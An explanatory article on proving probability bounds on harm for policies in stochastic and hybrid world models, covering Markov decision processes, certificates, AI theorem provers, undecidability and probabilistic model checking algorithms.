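# Proving probability bounds on harm in stochastic and hybrid world models

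## The claim to be proved: a policy, a world model and a limit on the probability of harm

Probabilistic safety verification means proving, for a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings, that the probability of a harmful event stays below a stated limit. The system may be an airbag, a network protocol, a robot or an AI program that controls a power grid. The proof covers every course of events that is possible in the model, each weighted by its probability, whereas testing only measures how often failures occur in a particular set of trials.

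*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates the earliest work to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. Engineers later applied the same methods to safety-critical machinery. Several technical standards set "safety integrity levels", which are acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and a proved limit on the probability of failure is the natural evidence that a system meets one. In an early case, researchers compared two airbag designs against the relevant standards and identified the exact causes of the violations they found.

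Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed requiring this type of evidence for advanced AI systems. Their framework has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the environment responds to the system's actions, including chance. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, the verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range, regardless of how it was built or whether anyone understands its internal workings. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, up to level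 10. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds only that a human can read and check the proof.

### Policies and models

A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Dalrymple and colleagues allow it to depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and to choose at random. Much of the verification literature uses the simpler *Markov policy*, which depends only on the present state. For example, a thermostat might switch the heater on below 19 °C, switch it off above 21 °C, and otherwise leave it as it is. The state here must include whether the heater is on. A neural network that steers a car is also a policy, but a far more complicated one.

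A *Markov chain* is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Suppose each attempt to send a message over a wireless link fails with probability 0.1, and the sender gives up after three failures. The states are "no failures yet", "one failure", "two failures", "delivered" and "lost". The probability of ending in "lost" is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. A continuous-time Markov chain stays in each state for a random length of time before jumping to the next, which suits events such as jobs arriving in a queue or hardware breaking down.

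A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds actions to a Markov chain. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action available in each state, the probabilities of the next state. For example, a delivery robot in a care home might be able to take a short crowded corridor or a long empty one, with a different chance of bumping into someone in each. Once the designer fixes a policy that selects one action in each state, based only on that state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

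Markov chains and MDPs of this sort move between separate states. Temperature, position and speed vary smoothly, and for them the usual model is a *stochastic differential equation* (SDE):

$$dX_t = f(X_t)\,dt + g(X_t)\,dW_t .$$

The term with $f$ is the drift, the predictable part of the motion. The term with $g$ is the noise, where $W_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random wandering, and $g$ sets its strength. For example, the temperature of an unheated room in winter drifts toward the outdoor temperature at a rate proportional to the difference, while draughts and passing people make it fluctuate.

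Put a heater in the room and the model becomes a *stochastic hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with discrete modes and jumps between them. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, use a heated room as their running example, with noise that stands for the weather and the occupants. *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2014) has a version with explicit modes, in discrete time:

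$$x(t+1) = (1-b)\,x(t) + c\,q(t+1) + b\,x_a + v(t).$$

Here $x$ is the room temperature, $q$ is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, $x_a = 6$ is the temperature toward which the unheated room cools, and $v$ is Gaussian noise. The constants are $b = 0.0167$ and $c = 0.8$. Without noise, a room at 20 °C loses about 0.23 degrees per step with the heater off and gains about 0.57 with it on. The goal is to keep the temperature between 17.5 and 22 °C.

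Chance can also enter a hybrid system in other places. *ProbReach* (2014) includes a bouncing ball whose launch speed is random but whose motion after launch is deterministic. In other models the jumps are random, as when a heater breaks down at a random time.

### The claim, stated formally

Let $\pi$ be the policy, $X_0$ the set of allowed initial states, $H$ the harm set (the states that the system must not reach), $T$ the time horizon and $\varepsilon$ the threshold. The claim is

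$$\text{for every } x_0 \in X_0:\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{x_0}\bigl(X_t \in H \text{ for some } t \in [0,T]\bigr) \le \varepsilon .$$

Wherever the system starts within the allowed set $X_0$, the probability that it enters the harm set $H$ by time $T$ is at most $\varepsilon$. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) states the equivalent claim, for both continuous and discrete time, that the state stays inside a safe set throughout the horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the heated room, $X_0$ might be all temperatures from 19 to 21 °C, $H$ all temperatures outside 17.5 to 22 °C, $T$ one day and $\varepsilon$ one in a thousand.

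The claim requires the bound to hold for every starting point $x_0$, not just on average. A policy that is very safe from most starting points but unsafe from one can have a low average probability of harm and still violate the bound.

"For some $t$" is inside the probability, which makes the claim much stronger than a limit at each separate moment. If the chance of harm at each of 100 steps is 1%, independently of the other steps, then a limit of 1% holds at every step, but the chance of harm at some step is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%. In continuous time, the claim covers every instant, including those between sensor readings, so a proof that covers only the sampled moments is incomplete.

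The threshold is usually above zero because zero is rarely attainable. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) notes that noise and disturbances make deterministic guarantees impractical for many systems. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so in the room model a single draught has a nonzero probability of exceeding any given size.

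A policy can also satisfy the claim without doing anything useful, as when a delivery robot never leaves its charging station and so never hits anyone. Researchers therefore often prove a *reach-avoid* property as well, namely that with at least a stated probability the system reaches a target set without entering the harm set on the way.

### Chance and worst-case choice

A modeller may be willing to assign probabilities to some of what happens to a system but have no defensible probabilities for the rest. The rest is usually modelled with *nondeterminism*, which means that the model lists the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the claim must hold for each one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe models of computer security in which nondeterminism represents an attacker's moves and probability represents the randomness in the protocol. Dalrymple and colleagues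 recommend using nondeterminism for people too, because human behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and readable.

Whether the model assigns probabilities to a person's movements or leaves them open can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose a person in the corridor steps left or right as the robot approaches, and the chance of a collision is 0.001 if they step left and 0.02 if they step right. If the model gives the step to the left a probability of 90%, the overall chance of a collision is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, and the robot meets a threshold of 0.01. If the model leaves the step open, the worse figure of 0.02 applies, and the robot fails. The worst-case claim is harder to prove, but it holds however often people step right.

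Nondeterminism adds another "for every" to the formal claim, over all the ways the environment might make its choices. MDPs can express this because their definition doesn't fix who picks the actions. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the minimum and maximum probability of reaching a set of states, taken over all strategies. When that set is the harm set, the minimum is the lowest probability of harm a policy can achieve, and the maximum is the highest a hostile environment can cause. If a designer and an adversary both have choices to make, the model is a stochastic game.

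### Finite and unlimited horizons

Without the time limit $T$, the system would have to stay safe forever, and for many noisy systems the probability of that is zero. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) points out that if the noise is unbounded, the probability of eventually entering any unsafe region is 1. In the heated room, for example, as long as the temperature is between 17.5 and 22 °C, the noise has at least some fixed probability $p > 0$ of pushing it out of that range at each step. The probability of staying in the range for $n$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, even if $p$ is one in a billion.

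An unlimited horizon makes sense when the danger eventually ends. The wireless message is eventually delivered or lost, and after that nothing more can happen to it. A continuous system is similar if its noise fades to nothing as it settles at a safe resting point. For other cases, *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) describes the requirements of infinite-time methods as often too conservative under Gaussian noise, and finite horizons as closer to practice because real systems operate for bounded periods. However, a finite-horizon claim doesn't cover anything that happens after $T$.

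### A bound on the model, not on the world

Every probability in the claim is a probability in the world model. If somebody props a window open, the constants in the room equation are wrong and the room may freeze, even though the proof is still correct for a room with its window shut. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four conditions under which an accepted proof guarantees the safety of a deployed system. One is that the verifier accepts only genuine proofs, and another is that the model proved safe corresponds to the deployed system. The proof itself cannot establish that correspondence, however careful it is. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least means writing them down. That seems right, but a written assumption can still be false, and errors in the model's probabilities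 need separate methods.

### Finding a policy, finding a certificate, checking it

Producing an accepted proof from a model involves three separate tasks. One is to find a policy that is safe enough. Another is to find a *certificate*, an object such as a table of numbers or a function, whose easily checked properties imply the bound. The third is to run a program, the *checker*, that tests whether the certificate has those properties. Classical verification starts from a finished system and skips the search for a policy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report a clear shift in recent years toward synthesis, in which software constructs a policy from the specification in a way that guarantees the policy meets it.

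Checking a table of harm probabilities can take much less computation than finding one. In a finite model, the harm probability of each state depends on those of its successors, often in loops, so a solver has to work out all the values together. A checker given a proposed table needs only one comparison per state. For the wireless message, the table might give 0.001 for "no failures yet", 0.01 for "one failure" and 0.1 for "two failures". To check the first entry, the program multiplies the chance of failing (0.1) by the next entry (0.01) and confirms that the result matches the 0.001 in the table.

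Measurements support this, though the saving in time is modest for finite models. Chatterjee and colleagues generated certificates for a large set of benchmark MDPs. This usually took less than a minute for models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually exceeded the 900-second limit for those with more than ten million. Their checker, which they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, needed a few seconds at about 100,000 states and usually under 30 seconds at about a million. Adding the checker still roughly doubled the total running time, largely because it read the files slowly.

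More importantly, a sound checker rejects a wrong certificate no matter what produced it, so the search program does not have to be trusted. It can be enormous, full of bugs or a neural network. Chatterjee and colleagues found errors in their own search code through such checks. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a program that checks formal proofs is a few hundred lines long, which people can read even when they cannot follow the proof.

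For continuous models the search is much harder, because the certificate is a function and there are infinitely many candidates. Checking a certificate is also harder, because the inequalities must hold at infinitely many points and a program can't test each one individually.

If the search for a certificate fails, the policy may be unsafe, or a certificate may exist in a form that nobody tried. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* also explains that, for any fixed set of axioms of the usual kind, some safe programs cannot be proved safe from those axioms.

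### What ARIA asks for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, has a programme on these questions that runs until the end of 2027. The original programme thesis, from early 2024, expressed hope for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". In the May 2026 revision, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann considers a timely international consensus less likely, and the programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof. She wants a modelling language that covers systems combining discrete control with continuous dynamics, chance and neural networks, without assuming that the set of states is finite.

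For evidence that a system meets its specification, Ammann lists a range of certificates, some classical and some learned by neural networks.

| Form of certificate | What it is |
|---|---|
| Barrier function | A function that is low where the system starts, high on the harm set, and limited in its (expected) growth |
| Abstract interpretation | A calculation with whole sets of values, which encloses everything a program can produce |
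| Branch-and-bound | A division of the state space into pieces, with a bound for each piece |
| Alethe or LFSC certificate | A step-by-step proof record from an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetical constraints have a solution |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | A function whose expected value falls until the system reaches its target, and which is high on the harm set |
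| Control barrier function | A function that marks out, in each state, the actions that keep the system safe |

Some of these do not yield a probability by themselves. For example, an SMT solver's proof record can show that a barrier function satisfies the required inequalities, and the barrier function then gives the probability bound.

For specifications, Ammann asks for claims in probabilistic temporal logic (a formal language for statements about what happens over time and how likely it is) and for counterfactual queries. Her example is a cap on how likely harm may be, measured against a "do-nothing counterfactual", that is, against what would have happened had the system not acted. This differs from the claim above in a way that matters in practice. Suppose that a power grid has a 2% chance of a blackout this winter if the AI controller does nothing. A flat threshold of 1% then condemns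 a controller that halves neither the risk nor adds to it, although it has done no harm. One natural way to write the relative version is

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{harm}) - \Pr\nolimits^{\text{nothing}}(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon .$$

Proving this from separate bounds requires an upper bound on the first probability and a lower bound on the second. Upper bounds on both would not be enough, because the true risk of doing nothing might be far smaller than its upper bound, and the comparison would then overstate how much the controller reduces risk.

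## Why success at mathematical theorem proving does not directly yield these proofs

A bound on the probability of harm is a mathematical theorem, and by late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades. Much of that ability carries over to proving that a delivery robot, for example, is safe, but a safety proof also involves work that is never needed to prove a famous conjecture.

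### How an AI prover works

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, is software for writing mathematics in a formal language that a computer can check. Each contains a small program, the *kernel*, that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. An AI prover is a program, usually built around a language model, that writes such proofs.

The prover is given a formal statement, such as $x^2 - 2x + 2 > 0$ for every real number $x$, which Lean displays as the goal. The prover proposes a step, such as rewriting the left side as $(x-1)^2 + 1$. Lean carries out the step and displays what remains to be proved, $(x-1)^2 + 1 > 0$. The prover then cites a library theorem that squares are never negative, which finishes the proof. If the prover had written $(x-1)^2 + 2$ instead, Lean would have returned an error, because the two sides are not equal. Most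 theorems allow many possible steps at each point, most of which don't lead to a proof, so the prover searches through a branching tree of partial proofs. When a branch has no goals left, Lean's kernel checks the whole proof and accepts or rejects it.

The kernel rejects wrong proofs, so nobody has to trust the prover, just as nobody has to trust the program that searches for a certificate. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore calls proof writing one of the best uses of language models.

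Developers can also use the kernel's verdict to train the prover. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes an influential example, AlphaProof, whose full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. People had written too few formal proofs to train it on, so the developers used another language model to translate about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Each proof that the kernel accepted reinforced AlphaProof's language model, which could then solve harder problems.

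At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. During the contest, AlphaProof kept training on self-generated variations of the problems.

### The record by late 2026

AI provers have since moved from competition problems to research. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running a general-purpose language model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that records which theorems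 depend on which, so many agents can work in parallel.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It implies that certain polynomials cannot be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two companies published their proofs about four hours apart, both with formal versions. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages and its Lean version about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026).

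Proofs about software are closer to verifying a policy, since a policy is also a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of security properties for 239 entry points to the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact claim, which is that for inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

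Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did similar work on the messaging app Signal in *AlphaProof Code*, using AI agents to write 6.5 million lines of Lean that prove security properties of the app's actual machine code.

### Someone has to write the statement

In a competition problem or Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement to prove is already given. For a policy, someone has to assemble the statement from the policy, the world model, the initial states, the harm set, the horizon and the threshold. If the policy is a neural network with a million weights, the statement includes all of them.

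Software can do much of the assembly. For the 123 libraries, it converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Fuzz tests run a program on many varied inputs to look for crashes, and the conversion worked because a crash means much the same thing in every program. The definition of harm and the world model both differ between a care home and a power grid, so people have to choose them case by case.

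The kernel cannot detect a bad choice of formal statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. The misstated version used such a subtraction in place of an exact equation, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied it for every even number from 6 upward. The proof passed all six kernel checks.

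A safety specification can fail in the same way. Suppose an engineer defines the harm set of the heated room as all temperatures below 17.5 °C *and* above 22 °C, when they meant "or". No temperature satisfies both conditions, so the harm set is empty, and a prover will quickly and correctly prove that the probability of harm is zero.

Mathematicians can check a formal statement against an existing library, but engineers often have no such reference. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but no library contains the correct model of a particular care home. The Signal project dealt with the lack of a reference by having people guide the writing of the specifications and approve them before the proof search began. The specifications and the processor model come to about 26,000 lines, or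 0.4% of the length of the proofs. That is still a lot to read carefully, but far more practical than reading the proofs.

### The statement may be false

The claim that a policy keeps the probability of harm below a threshold may be false, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which was true before anyone could prove it. If the claim is false, someone has to change the policy. AI provers already deal with false statements in other settings. AlphaProof looks for disproofs as well as proofs, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the AI in the library project found hundreds of bugs and prepared fixes for them.

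Probability makes false claims harder to recognise. A single input that crashes a library disproves the claim that it never crashes, but one simulated collision does not disprove the claim that a delivery robot has at most one collision per million trips. If the true rate were two per million, ten million simulated trips would produce about 20 collisions, compared with about 10 for a robot exactly at the threshold. This would be strong evidence that the claim is false, but disproving it would require a separate theorem showing that the probability of a collision is above the threshold.

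Repairs are harder too. A programmer can often fix a memory error by changing only a few lines, but retraining a neural network to behave better in one corridor may change its behavior in all the others, including those where the old policy was provably safe.

### A true bound may be too loose

A correct proof can give a bound that is too loose to show that a system is safe. Suppose the heated room has a probability of 0.00005 of being too cold at each of 1,000 steps. Adding these probabilities proves that the probability of its ever being too cold is at most 0.05. But if each cold spell lasts about 50 steps, the sum counts every spell about 50 times, and the true probability is only about 0.001. If the safety threshold is 0.01, the room meets it, but the proved bound of 0.05 is too high to show this.

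Writing the threshold into the statement formally avoids the problem, since a proof of a 0.05 bound then doesn't count. The difficulty is then in finding a proof. A kernel that only accepts or rejects will reject an attempt that reaches 0.011 just as it rejects one that reaches 0.9, although the first nearly succeeded. Numerical optimisation can use the bound as a score and improve it gradually, so it suits this part of the task better than a search guided only by whether the kernel accepts.

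### Millions of inequalities instead of one argument

Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a long chain of ideas, whereas a proof about a neural controller may need only a short argument but an enormous amount of arithmetic. One common approach divides the state space into small boxes and proves an inequality on each, which requires bounding the neural network's outputs over the whole box. If each state variable is divided into 100 intervals, four variables give 100 million boxes and six give a trillion.

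AI provers can produce long proofs. OpenNET puts the library proofs at about 180 million lines in total, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. At that rate, about 33 lines per instruction, a program twice as long would need a proof twice as long. But the number of boxes grows a hundredfold with each extra variable. Even at one line per box, the proofs for a trillion boxes would be more than 5,000 times as long as all the library proofs together. Ammann doubts that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable is always tractable, which is one reason ARIA's programme is interested in certificates.

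For arithmetic on this scale, a specialised solver is usually faster than a language model that writes out proof steps. However, the solver's results still need checking, and a kernel calculates much more slowly than ordinary compiled code. Lean therefore offers native evaluation, which runs a calculation as compiled code and takes the result as an axiom. This adds the compiler to the *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid.

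*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, "proves" the theorem in a few lines by exploiting a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of a text operation and the compiled version. For a piece of text at an astronomically large position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the entire original text. Combining the two results produced a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Anthropic's real proof of the theorem relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so this trick could not have produced it.

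### Every retrained policy needs a new proof

Fermat's Last Theorem needs proving only once, but a proof about a neural policy applies to one set of weights, so a new proof is needed whenever training changes them. Eleven days was fast for a formalisation that people had expected to take years, but it would be too slow for a company that updates its robots every week, let alone for a check that must finish before the robot's next action.

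A new proof can sometimes reuse part of an old one. A designer might prove that the robot is safe enough as long as its speed in each part of the building stays under a certain limit, whatever the policy otherwise does. After retraining, the designer only has to prove that the new policy respects the limits. But the bound must cover the worst policy within those limits, so it may be much looser than a bound for the actual policy.

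### What no prover can always do

Better AI can reduce these difficulties, but some limits apply to every algorithm. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every instance in finite time.

One such problem is deciding whether a given *hybrid automaton*, which is a hybrid system without probabilities, can ever reach a given mode. In the 1990s Thomas Henzinger and colleagues worked out for which kinds of hybrid automaton an algorithm can decide this. No algorithm can decide it for hybrid automata in general, because they can simulate a computer.

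Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine with only two counters, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero, can carry out any computation. A hybrid automaton can imitate this machine by storing each counter's value $n$ as a continuous variable $x = 2^{-n}$. A jump that halves $x$ adds one to the counter, and a jump that doubles $x$ subtracts one. The counter is at zero exactly when $x = 1$. Each mode of the automaton stands for a line of the machine's program, and the mode to be avoided stands for the line at which the program stops. The automaton therefore reaches that mode exactly when the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they stop.

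Adding probabilities doesn't make the problem decidable. A stochastic hybrid system may have no noise, and if it also has a single starting state and no nondeterministic choices, its probability of harm is either 0 or 1. An algorithm that could decide for every such system whether this probability is at most 0.01 could also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

Checking the inequalities can also be undecidable. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". It can in principle settle any polynomial inequality, though the time needed grows very quickly with the number of variables. But models of pendulums, robot arms and power grids also contain the sine function, and no such algorithm exists for statements that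 include sine.

The reason is that $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero exactly when $x$ is a whole number, so sine lets a statement about real numbers express facts about whole numbers. Consider the inequality

$$(a^3+b^3-c^3)^2+\sin^2(\pi a)+\sin^2(\pi b)+\sin^2(\pi c)>0\quad\text{for all real } a,b,c\ge 1 .$$

No term on the left can be negative, so the sum is zero only if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are whole numbers with $a^3+b^3=c^3$. The inequality is therefore equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. It is true, but the left side can be very close to zero. For $a=9$, $b=10$ and $c=\sqrt[3]{1729}\approx 12.0023$, it is about 0.00005. Other polynomial equations can replace $a^3+b^3=c^3$, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they have whole-number solutions.

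These results rule out a method that always succeeds, but a proof may still exist for any particular robot or power grid. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem even though no algorithm can settle all equations of that general type. The constructions also depend on conditions that are absent from many engineering problems. The automaton has to distinguish $2^{-1000}$ from $2^{-1001}$ exactly, and a little noise in $x$ would spoil the encoding. The inequality with sine has to hold over an unlimited range. If an inequality of this kind holds with some margin everywhere on a bounded region, dividing the region finely enough will prove it, although the number of pieces may be impractical.

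An engineer who cannot prove one policy safe can instead deploy one that they can prove safe, whereas a mathematician trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem cannot substitute an easier theorem. A verifier that returns only "proved" or "unknown" is therefore usable, provided that people do not deploy policies marked "unknown". When nobody finds a proof, Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a weaker guarantee, an estimate of the bound that converges as the computer spends more time on it.

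### Provers can write the theory and propose certificates

A defender of AI provers can answer most of the difficulties above by dividing the work. An AI prover first proves a general theorem once, in Lean or a similar system: if a function satisfies certain inequalities, the probability of harm is at most a given bound. For each policy, an AI model then proposes a function, and a solver or the proof system's kernel checks the inequalities. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems this way, though only for systems without randomness. Proving the general theorem for random processes requires a formal library of probability theory.

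This division of labour keeps the main advantage of theorem proving, that a wrong guess does no harm. AlphaProof learned from whether the kernel accepted its proofs, and a model that proposes certificates could be trained in the same way with a certificate checker. The checker can often return more than a rejection, such as a specific state in which an inequality fails, and the model can learn from that too.

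The approach largely removes the need to assemble each statement by hand. Given a policy and a world model in a formal language, software can fill in the general theorem and list the inequalities that remain. The general theorem already contains the long mathematical argument, so nobody has to repeat it for each new policy. Loose bounds are less of a problem because an AI model can try many kinds of function that a person would not have time to explore. If the AI model finds no certificate, it can propose a different policy along with a new certificate.

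After retraining, the general theorem still holds and the old certificate is a sensible first guess, but every inequality that involves the policy needs checking again. For a large neural network, that may still mean checking millions of boxes. Someone also still has to choose the world model and harm set. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust in the results will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases in these.

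## Computing harm probabilities in finite models

When a world model has finitely many states, software can compute the probability of harm directly, so nobody has to write a new proof for each policy. In this technique, called probabilistic model checking, a program reads a model file and a formal question about the model, then returns a number or a yes-or-no answer. The best-known programs are PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset, whose component for MDPs is mcsta.

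A simple example is a robot driving to a charging dock. In the state "normal", it docks safely with probability 0.9 and otherwise becomes "degraded", perhaps because a wheel has started to slip. A degraded robot has two possible actions. "Repair" returns it to normal with probability 0.5, leads to harm with probability 0.05, and otherwise gets it to the dock. "Press on" gets it to the dock with probability 0.9 and leads to harm with probability 0.1. The specification requires the probability of harm, starting from normal, to be at most 0.6%.

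### From a model file to a list of states

In the PRISM language, which Storm also reads, the model looks like this:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 normal, 1 degraded, 2 docked, 3 harm
  [drive]   s=0  -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [repair]  s=1  -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=3) + 0.45:(s'=2);
  [pressOn] s=1  -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [end]     s>=2 -> 1:true;
endmodule
label "harm" = s=3;
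```

Each line that begins with square brackets gives an action, the condition under which it is available, and its possible results with their probabilities. The symbol `s'` stands for the next value of `s`. The query `Pmin=? [ F "harm" ]` returns the lowest probability of eventually reaching harm across all policies, and `Pmax=?` returns the highest.

The program starts the list of states with the initial one, applies every available action, and adds each resulting state that is not yet on the list. It repeats this for the added states until nothing new appears. The robot has only four states, but if a model contains a counter that can grow forever, the search never ends. Stormvogel, a Python library for building models, therefore has a size limit that users can adjust, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*.

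Next, the program looks for states whose harm probability can be determined without knowing the exact probabilities of the possible moves. "Harm" gets the value 1, and "docked" gets 0 because no path leads from it to harm. Only "normal" and "degraded" need arithmetic. If the robot could also wait in the normal state indefinitely, this search alone would show that the minimum harm probability is 0, since a robot that always waits never harms anyone.

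Many programs also sort the remaining states into groups whose members can all reach one another. They solve the groups nearest the end of the process first, so each later calculation can use finished values.

### The Bellman equations

Let $x_n$ and $x_d$ be the probabilities of eventual harm from "normal" and "degraded". If the robot always repairs, then

$$x_n = 0.1\,x_d, \qquad x_d = 0.5\,x_n + 0.05 .$$

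Substituting the first equation into the second gives $x_d = 0.05\,x_d + 0.05$, so $x_d = 1/19$ and $x_n = 1/190$, or about 0.53%. If the robot always presses on, $x_d = 0.1$ and $x_n = 0.01$, or 1%. Only the policy of always repairing meets the 0.6% threshold.

Comparing every policy in this way soon becomes impossible, because a model with 1,000 states and two actions in each has $2^{1000}$ policies of this simple kind. The *Bellman equations* put the choice of action inside the equations instead:

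$$x_s = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'} .$$

Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. For the robot, the equation for the degraded state becomes $x_d = \min(0.5\,x_n + 0.05,\ 0.1)$. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the worst case. If the designer controls the choice between repairing and pressing on, the minimum of 1/190 applies and the robot passes, but if a hurried member of staff may press either button, the maximum of 1% applies and it fails.

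The minimum also assumes that the policy can observe the current state. A robot without a wheel-slip sensor can't tell when it is degraded, so it can't limit repairs to those times. Volk and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a children's board game in which someone secretly removes fruit before play begins. The best winning probability is 0.666 for a player who knows what is missing and 0.660 for one who doesn't. In general, no algorithm can compute the best probability under such limited information, although programs can often bound it. The maximum harm probability is still a valid upper bound for policies with limited information, because it covers every policy.

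### Solving the equations

*Linear programming* is a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. For the robot's lowest harm probability, the program maximises $x_n + x_d$ subject to

$$x_n \le 0.1\,x_d, \qquad x_d \le 0.5\,x_n + 0.05, \qquad x_d \le 0.1 .$$

Each constraint limits a state's value to at most the risk of taking one action there. Maximising the sum of the values makes each equal to the risk of the least risky action, which again gives 1/190 and 1/19. For the worst case, the program minimises the sum and reverses the inequalities.

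*Policy iteration* starts with any policy and improves it. Suppose it starts with pressing on, which gives $x_n = 0.01$ and $x_d = 0.1$. With these values, repairing would have a risk of $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.055$, which is less than 0.1, so the algorithm switches to repairing. Solving the equations for the new policy gives $x_d = 1/19$, and switching back to pressing on would raise this to 0.1. No switch lowers the risk, so the policy is optimal.

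*Value iteration* starts with 0 for every undecided state and repeatedly substitutes the current values into the right side of the Bellman equations. For the normal state this gives 0, 0.005, 0.005, 0.00525 and so on, approaching 1/190. After $k$ rounds, the value is the lowest achievable probability of harm within $k$ steps, so if the safety claim covers only $T$ steps, $T$ rounds give the exact answer, apart from rounding errors. The best policy may then need to depend on how many steps are left.

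In theory linear programming is the best of these methods, because its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, whereas policy iteration and value iteration can need exponentially many steps. In practice the ranking is different. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, compared the methods on 80 benchmarks, with 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory for each. They chose benchmarks that took at least one algorithm more than five seconds and at least one algorithm less than two minutes. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from a known reference value by more than 0.1% of that value.

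| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration in Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration in mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Best linear programming solver (Gurobi, in Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Best linear programming solver with exact fractions (SoPlex) | 10 | 0 | 70 |

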